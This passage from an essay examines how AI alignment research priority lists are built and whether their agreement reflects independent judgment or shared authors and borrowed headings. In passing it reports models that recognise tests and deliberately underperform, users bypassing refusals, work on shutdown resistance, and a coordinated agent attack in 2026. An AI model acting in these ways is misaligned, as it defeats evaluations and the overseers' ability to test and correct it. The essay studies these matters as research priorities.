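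A 2009 exercise on global biodiversity gathered 2,291 questions from 761 people and cut them to 100. If the IAPS survey had used this method, the 16 research directions that its respondents suggested too late would have been put to a vote with the rest.

The method moves some of the selection bias instead of removing it. The first list depends on whom the participants know, and the final list depends on who comes to the meeting. The organisers also want questions that a research team could realistically answer, phrased so that the answer doesn't depend on a value judgment. These criteria help researchers design studies, but they would exclude some questions that alignment researchers care about. For example, they would rule out "Whose values should an AI system follow?" but allow "How do people in six countries want a chatbot to handle religious questions?"

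The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that began in 2004, goes further in deciding who may vote. It organises partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians, each of which produces a list of research priorities for one condition or type of care, usually ten. A partnership takes these steps:

1. A steering group with members from each side agrees the scope.
2. A public survey asks people what they want research to answer.
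3. The team combines similar answers into questions and checks existing evidence, so that it can remove questions that researchers have already answered.
4. A second survey shortens the list.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians meet at a workshop to agree the final order.

The Alliance publishes a guidebook for this process, and partnerships publish their questions. This lets outsiders see which questions reached the later stages and which didn't, something they can't do with the Singapore Consensus.

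Researchers who aren't also clinicians can advise a partnership but don't vote on its priorities, which removes the most obvious self-interest. This rule works in medicine because clinicians who treat the condition still bring expert knowledge, and patients know what living with it is like. In alignment, nearly everyone who understands the technical problems well enough to rank them also does research on them. Security staff and people who run AI systems for hospitals or banks could play a similar role to clinicians, but only for problems that existing systems have.

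### Solomon's criticism of consensus conferences

Choosing a panel carefully doesn't guarantee that its meeting achieves anything. The philosopher of science Miriam Solomon argues this about medical consensus conferences in *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015). Her main example is the NIH programme that ran from 1977 to 2013. It chose panellists with no known position on the question, had them listen to experts in public, and asked them to write a joint statement within about three days.

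The NIH intended these conferences to resolve scientific controversies. Solomon argues that they usually came too late, because the evidence had already led researchers to agree. The conferences then mostly told doctors and the public what specialists had already concluded. She accepts that this can be useful, but an institution that claims to settle disputes should not get credit for those that trials have settled. She also criticises the schedule, which had panellists drafting late into the night, when they may accept a sentence just to finish.

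Her criticism leaves organisers with an awkward choice of timing. If they wait until the evidence is clear, the conference adds little except publicity. If they meet earlier, the panel has to agree on a text before anyone knows the answer, and the agreement may reflect the deadline or the chair more than the evidence. Medical organisers could wait for a trial, but many alignment problems have no date by which the evidence will be clear, so a conference on them will nearly always meet too early. A record of the disagreements is therefore more useful than an agreed text, since some of the dissenters may turn out to be right.

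### When nobody can check the answer

The tendency to favour one's own specialty probably carries over to alignment. It requires only that people have spent years on a subject and want others to value it, and interpretability researchers fit that description as well as surgeons do.

Li's other finding, that reviewers know more about work in their own area, is less certain to apply to alignment. NIH reviewers could learn which projects in their area succeeded because results came in within a few years. Alignment researchers get this kind of feedback on some problems. Someone who designs defences against jailbreaks may find out within days that an attacker has broken them. But a researcher who studies how to supervise systems far more capable than people has no such systems to test, and must rely on theory and on experiments with weaker models. Specialists' advantage in knowledge may therefore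 be smallest on problems about future systems, while their bias is no smaller. If so, outsiders should have more say over how important those problems are than Li's results suggest.

Medicine could eventually test whether the surgeons' panel or the mixed panel was closer to the truth about carotid surgery, but nobody can run a trial comparing a world that solves an alignment problem with one that doesn't. Even in medicine, some lists have no correct answer. Brookes and colleagues say that accuracy can't be assessed for a set of outcomes that patients and professionals consider essential, so they measured agreement instead. Alignment organisers will often have to do the same, but agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy when the question is which research would prevent a disaster.

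Some ratings are easier to check, such as the IAPS survey's tractability scores. If a funder spends roughly the $10 million that the question assumed, independent judges could later decide whether progress occurred and compare their findings with what specialists and outsiders predicted. This would show whether alignment specialists have the advantage that Li found at the NIH, though it wouldn't test the importance ratings.

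The missing experiment on panel membership would also be fairly cheap. An organiser with 200 willing researchers could randomly divide them into four panels of 50, give two panels a draft list and ask the other two to start from open submissions. Differences between panels with the same instructions would show how much a list varies by chance, and any larger difference between the two methods would show the influence of the draft. To test membership itself, the organiser could repeat the exercise with panels drawn from different specialties. A funder would then know how much of a published ranking depended on whom the organisers had invited, though not which list was right.

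## Whether agreement between the lists is independent

The obvious way to check a list of open problems is to compare it with other lists. When teams using different methods name the same problems, their lists seem to confirm each other, but the confirmation is much weaker if the teams took their headings from the same document, asked the same people, or learned the subject from the same few papers. We can use "shared framing" to mean the common categories, vocabulary and sources that lead people to the same list without separate inquiry.

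### Where four lists agree

The table below compares the 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues, the 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues, the 2025 shallow review by Arb Research, and the 105 research areas that O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate. The marks depend only on headings:

- "Central" means that the problem has a main heading: one of the survey's 18 challenges, a numbered section of the main Singapore report, a main section of the review, or one of the questionnaire's 20 categories.
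- "Mentioned" means that it has only a smaller heading or entry, or a heading in the Singapore companion report on agents.
- "Absent" means that the contents page or list of entries has no heading for it, though the text may still discuss it.

| Problem | Anwar and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Arb Research | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable evaluation | Central | Central | Central | Central |
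| Interpretability | Central | Absent | Central | Central |
| Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Central |
| Robustness to attack | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central |
| Multi-agent risks | Central | Mentioned | Central | Central |
| Specifying values | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central |
| Corrigibility | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
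| Agent foundations | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |

All four lists give evaluation a main heading, and the first five entries under *Evals* in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) contain 69 papers. Every list also has something on overseeing stronger systems, robustness, multi-agent risks and values.

The disagreement over interpretability may be smaller than it looks. The Singapore contents page shows only two levels of headings, while the survey's shows three, so interpretability could easily be part of the Singapore section on verification without being listed. On a generous reading, the companion report's principle of legibility might also count as interpretability.

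Other marks depend on how a team divides the subject. Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has no main section on overseeing more capable systems, only entries such as debate and the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Yet oversight is central to the review by another count, because it links 26 agendas to the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, the second-highest total among its 13 core problems.

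The lists differ more clearly on corrigibility and agent foundations. Only the review, which covers every post on the Alignment Forum, has entries on both. The Singapore mark for corrigibility is generous because it rests on the companion report's principle of interruptibility, and an agent with a working stop button can still have a reason to keep people from pressing it.

The survey and the questionnaire have the same mark for six of the eight problems. No other pair of lists matches on more than four. With so few problems and such rough marks, the match could be chance, but these two lists also have the best-documented connection.

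### Borrowed headings

O'Brien and colleagues drew largely on the 2024 survey for their categories, and some of their headings follow it closely. For example, all five parts of the survey's challenge on the risks of individual agents reappear in the questionnaire's category on the same subject.

| Heading in the 2024 survey | Area in the questionnaire | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| "LLM-agents May Be Lifelong Learners" and "Goal-Directedness Incentivizes Undesirable Behaviors" | Lifelong learning and goal-directedness in LLM agents | 3.67 |
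| "Natural Language Underspecifies Goals" | Robustness to underspecification | 4.17 |
| "Difficulty of Robust Oversight and Monitoring" | Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents | 4.67 |
| "Safety Risks from Affordances Provided to LLM-agents" | Evaluating tool affordances for LLM-agents | 4.11 |

The area on oversight and monitoring came fourth in the final ranking, which is some evidence that the problem matters, because its raters made a new judgment about its importance. Its appearance on both lists is hardly evidence at all, because the raters didn't independently decide that monitoring agents was a separate problem, which Anwar and colleagues had decided a year earlier.

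The first row may also explain why none of the survey's headings or 105 areas names corrigibility. A respondent who cared about corrigibility might have rated the area on "undesirable behaviors" due to goal-directedness, since resistance to shutdown could come under it.

O'Brien and colleagues added many areas, including 13 on securing models and hardware, and others on decision theory and on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the environment they reason about. The last two belong to agent foundations, which the survey had left out as beyond its scope. Eleven people rated embedded agency, and only six areas had more raters. Its average importance rating was 3.55, a little above neutral. The raters had chosen a whole category on theory rather than this one area, but the result still suggests that its absence from the survey is weak evidence about whether experts would be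 interested in it.

In their 2024 survey, Anwar and colleagues write that they build on earlier collections of problems, including the 2016 list by Amodei and co-authors and the 2021 list by Hendrycks and co-authors. The 2025 draft of *The Singapore Consensus* drew on the survey, and the 2026 edition drew on the 2025 text. A heading could therefore have passed from a 2016 paper to a 2026 consensus in three steps, with each team making only small changes. The questionnaire and the Singapore draft also drew on work by Anka Reuel and colleagues.

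In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues refer readers who want further grounds for setting priorities to the International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. The Consensus covers many of the same subjects as their survey, but a funder might not notice that it used the survey as a source. Their comparison with a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues is more informative, because that survey asked about a different list of items, companies' safety practices, and also favoured tests of dangerous capabilities.

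O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make their list of areas reflect "consensus expert opinion" about which approaches were important and distinct. This is sensible for comparing approaches that experts already recognise, but it means some of the consensus in the results came from the choice of questions.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has the weakest connection to the other lists. It includes the Singapore Consensus and the IAPS survey among related reviews, but its headings started from its own earlier edition. In the interpretability section, Arb Research mentions two other ways of dividing the subject and says that neither was useful for describing what people were doing. Rejecting those divisions makes the review more independent than adopting them would have.

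### Shared people

The same people also appear in several exercises, as authors, organisers or commenters.

| Exercises | People in both |
|---|---|
| 2024 survey and 2025 Singapore Consensus | Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Casper, Tegan Maharaj, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| 2024 survey and 2026 Singapore Consensus | Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Casper, Tegan Maharaj, Alan Chan |
| 2024 survey and the people O'Brien and colleagues thank | Usman Anwar, Peter Hase, David Krueger |
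| 2026 Singapore Consensus and the people Arb Research thanks | Stephen Casper, Mary Phuong, Tan Zhi-Xuan |

Only five of the survey's 42 authors took part in either Singapore meeting, but three of them probably had much more influence on the headings than they would have had as ordinary participants. Bengio and Maharaj sat on the committees behind both editions, and Casper helped write both.

There may be more overlap among the questionnaire's anonymous respondents. At least seven of the survey's authors, including Casper, Chan and Bengio, had first-authored example papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to choose whom to invite. Nobody outside the project can tell whether any of them replied.

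Multi-agent risk is an example of how a few people can contribute to agreement between lists. Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan co-wrote the 2024 survey, which includes multi-agent risk as one of its 18 challenges. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 paper led by Hammond when they interpret their high scores as a sign of growing concern. Arb Research names Hammond and an "Allan Chan", presumably the same person, under two of the agendas in its new section on multi-agent work. Chan also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Hammond and Chan may well be right about the risk, and many other people work on it, but the four lists did not each identify it independently.

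### How much a hundred opinions are worth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a result that explains why independence matters. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability, p, of being right, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

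over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. If p is more than one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. With p at 60 per cent, a single person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 people about 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 people about 98 per cent.

The calculation fails without independence. If 100 of the 101 people copy the remaining one, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than an individual when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the question is misleading, a majority of 101 independent people is right about 2 per cent of the time.

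Researchers who write lists are somewhere between complete independence and complete copying. A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of what this does to an average rating. Suppose that n people each make an error with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If m people made completely independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

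m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between participants' judgments is 0.1, 100 participants provide about as much information as 9 independent ones, or about 3 if the correlation is 0.3. The effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1 that limit is 10, so going from 100 participants to 1,000 adds less than one independent judgment.

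Nobody knows the correlation for any of these lists, so the figures only illustrate how quickly dependence can reduce the value of a large group. We can't calculate it from the ratings alone, because the formula concerns errors, which we could measure only if we knew the correct scores. For example, the 16 people who gave similar scores to detecting hidden capabilities may have agreed because they were all right.

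The formula also assumes that every pair of people is equally correlated, which is unrealistic. Suppose a panel has 90 insiders and 10 outsiders, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them. The 90 insiders are equivalent to about 3.2 independent judgments and the 10 outsiders to about 2.7. Replacing ten members of an all-insider panel with these outsiders would raise the effective number of independent judgments for a simple average from 3.3 to about 4, more than adding any number of insiders would. Safety and ethics researchers, who seldom write papers together, might form two such groups. The gain would be smaller if the outsiders knew much less about the questions, since their individual errors would be larger.

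### Do followers add any evidence?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a similar problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the people on each side. He argued that a follower who would agree with the leader whether or not the leader was right adds no evidence, so a guru with a thousand such followers counts as one opinion.

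Agreement between two lists is stronger evidence when they were compiled independently. Suppose that a researcher, Ana, lists 80 per cent of the problems that deserve a place and 20 per cent of the candidates that don't. If a problem starts with even odds of deserving a place, its appearance on her list raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If Ben, who is equally reliable and works separately, also lists it, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if Ben copies Ana's list, he would include the problem whether or not it deserved a place, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many other people copy her too.

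David Coady objected in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that followers have to decide whom to follow. If they are good at recognising reliable experts, Ana's large following is evidence that she is reliable. Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that an expert can rely on someone else's opinion and still assess it critically. Unlike a disciple, such an expert looks out for contrary evidence and takes responsibility for the belief.

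Goldman's argument allows for this, since he required only that the second person be at least partly able to tell true claims from false ones. Suppose that Carla reads Ana's list and keeps 95 per cent of the entries that deserve a place, but also 70 per cent of those that don't. Her agreement multiplies the odds that an entry deserves its place by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, raising them from 4 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1. Five readers like Carla who checked separately would raise the odds slightly more than one independent expert would. If all five had read the same papers and missed the same mistakes, they would raise the odds little more than Carla alone.

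O'Brien and colleagues are closer to Carla than to Ben, because some of the experts they consulted would probably have objected to a foolish entry. However, three of the 19 people they thank by name wrote the survey that supplied the initial categories. Those three knew the material very well but were less likely than a stranger to question how they had organised it.

Coady's reply gives less support here. O'Brien and colleagues say they chose the 2024 survey because it had a structured overview and well-defined categories that fitted current discussions among researchers. That is a reasonable way to choose a seed list, but a survey can fit current discussions even if those discussions are about the wrong things. The choice is therefore weak evidence that the survey's priorities are right.

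The replies by Coady and Lackey also apply better to entries than to gaps. A reader can check whether each heading makes sense, but noticing a missing one takes more thought. The questionnaire's respondents added 16 directions, which shows that people can find gaps if the organisers give them a chance. Those suggestions are probably more independent than the scores, because the questionnaire had not listed them.

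### Miller's three conditions

Boaz Miller's *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) starts from the fact that researchers can agree for bad reasons, such as a shared bias or a wish to present a united front against an opponent. Miller argued that outsiders should treat a consensus as knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He gave three conditions that make this likely: social calibration, apparent consilience of evidence, and social diversity.

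Social calibration means that the people who agree have the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their words. If they don't, they may only seem to agree. The lists meet this condition in part. *The Singapore Consensus* complains that researchers use "a variety of non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes", and it includes a glossary of its own terms. Its definition of "control" covers monitoring any system after its creation and intervening where necessary. In the shallow review, "control" means getting useful work from a system that may be actively trying to subvert its safety measures. Someone who counted "control" as a priority on both lists would be combining two rather different subjects.

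A common vocabulary satisfies this condition but also makes copying easier, which is a problem for anyone worried about shared framing. Researchers can use the same terms and still be independent if they test claims separately. Doctors, for example, can all use the same definition of a stroke and still run independent trials of a treatment.

The claim that current evaluations are unreliable has strong consilience, meaning that different kinds of evidence support it. Anwar and colleagues list several separate faults, including scores that change with the wording of a prompt and test questions that have leaked into training data. Later work has found models that recognise a test or deliberately underperform on it. Detecting these problems takes different experiments, so a mistake in one experiment wouldn't undermine the rest.

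The evidence for corrigibility as a problem in very capable systems is weaker, since it is mainly a theoretical argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. Researchers have begun to test shutdown resistance in current models, but those results may not apply to very capable ones. Another list that names the problem adds a new kind of evidence only if its organisers examined the question in a new way.

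Social diversity protects against biases particular to one group, such as a company's employees or a country's officials. The Singapore meetings were the most diverse, with participants from competing companies and more than ten countries. The survey's authors and the questionnaire's respondents were much less varied. But the Singapore participants commented on a shared draft, so their different backgrounds would help only if they felt able to challenge its categories.

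The conditions support some claims on the lists much more than others. Researchers agree that evaluations are unreliable and that attackers can get round safeguards, and the best explanation is that they know these things to be true. Knowledge is a less convincing explanation for how the lists divide the field, because borrowing alone explains much of that. It is harder still to judge whether one problem deserves more money than another, and only O'Brien and colleagues gave their experts a direct way to compare them.

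### The same failures, seen by everyone

Researchers who had never read one another's lists might still produce similar ones, because they see the same methods fail. Anybody who tries to protect a chatbot soon finds that users can bypass its refusals, and anybody who runs safety tests has to deal with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers today would therefore probably include robustness and evaluation in their lists, whatever they had read.

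Recent developments support this explanation. Bengio and colleagues report that developers release models with biological and chemical capabilities whose safeguards people can consistently circumvent. They also describe evaluation awareness and other behaviour that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety tests. Arb Research reached the same conclusion another way, giving evaluation its own section after going through hundreds of papers. The questionnaire's respondents had rated the detection of hidden capabilities highly before either document existed. It seems very unlikely that all of them would have ignored evaluation if Anwar and colleagues had never written about it.

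Shared evidence explains why the lists cover similar subjects better than it explains why they use similar headings. Evaluation problems could have led O'Brien and colleagues to include agent monitoring, but wouldn't have led them to divide agent risks into almost the same parts as the survey. Shared evidence also doesn't easily explain why the two most closely connected lists both lack a heading on corrigibility, given that the review has one.

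Shared evidence also limits how reliable agreement can be. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004), Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed that adding jurors can't overcome a flaw in the evidence they all see. If that evidence points the right way 90 per cent of the time and each juror usually interprets it correctly, the chance of a correct majority rises towards 90 per cent as the jury grows, but no further.

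Alignment researchers mostly study language models from a few companies, and they learn only about incidents that someone has detected and disclosed. If a different type of system turns out to be more dangerous, or the worst failures are the hardest to detect, thousands of researchers could draw the same wrong conclusion from the evidence they have. Their errors would be correlated even if none of them had copied a heading from another list.

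Shared evidence probably accounts for most of the lists' agreement that evaluation and robustness are unsolved, and shared framing for much of the similarity between the survey's categories and the questionnaire's. Multi-agent risk is harder to attribute to either, because companies deployed many more agents in 2025 while some of the same researchers were drawing attention to agents on several lists.

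### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most direct test is to collect lists from people who haven't seen a seed list. If separate groups still name evaluation, robustness and multi-agent risk, borrowed headings can't be the main reason for the agreement. Experienced alignment researchers are poor subjects because most have already read the existing lists and would reuse their categories.

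A single postdoctoral researcher wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, and a commenter who had helped make a similar taxonomy a year earlier suggested checking how well the two matched. A close match would be impressive if the researcher had never seen the earlier taxonomy or anything derived from it. But the researcher doesn't explain in the post how they arrived at the headings, so readers couldn't tell from the comparison why the two were similar.

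People from outside the field would be better subjects. An organiser could recruit engineers who investigate accidents in aviation, medicine or nuclear power, and give them detailed reports of AI incidents without any commentary by alignment researchers. The engineers would then list what they thought people needed to find out to prevent similar incidents. If they independently asked how to build tests that a model can't recognise, this would be good evidence that people can identify the problem from the incidents alone. They would be less likely to suggest agent foundations, but that would be weak evidence against it, because the case for it doesn't depend on past incidents.

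The choice of reports could still bias the results. If alignment researchers selected the incidents, they might choose ones that illustrate problems they already had in mind. A random sample from a large incident database would reduce this bias, but it wouldn't correct for people reporting some kinds of incidents more than others.

Timing provides another test, and it needs no new recruits. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came in July 2026, after the second Singapore meeting and long after the other three lists. If several teams with no common members or sources now make coordination between agents a main heading, the attack would explain the change better than the 2024 survey would. If the subject rises only on lists already connected to the survey's authors, shared framing would be a more plausible explanation. The test would require teams to publish their sources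 and drafts, and most currently publish only some of this information.

Shared mistakes and arbitrary choices are also evidence that lists are not independent. Two students who both write that 7 × 8 is 56 may have worked alone, but if both write 54, a teacher will suspect that one copied the other. Similarly, two lists that both include interpretability may be responding to the same facts, but two that divide agent risks into the same unusual parts probably share a source. Researchers could measure how much the teams borrowed by systematically comparing the lists' wording and subdivisions, though this wouldn't show whether the borrowed headings were good.

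An organiser could also measure how well commenters check a draft by adding a few plausible but unimportant problems before circulating it, and telling commenters that the draft contains some without saying which. If commenters kept 95 per cent of the genuine entries and only 20 per cent of the planted ones, their agreement would multiply the odds that an entry is important by nearly five. If they kept 90 per cent of the planted ones, it would multiply the odds by only about 1.06. Agreement from someone who accepts everything would leave the odds unchanged. The warning would make commenters more careful than usual, so the result would be an upper limit on how much an ordinary round of comments adds. The organiser would also need independent judges who hadn't read the draft to confirm that the planted problems were unimportant.
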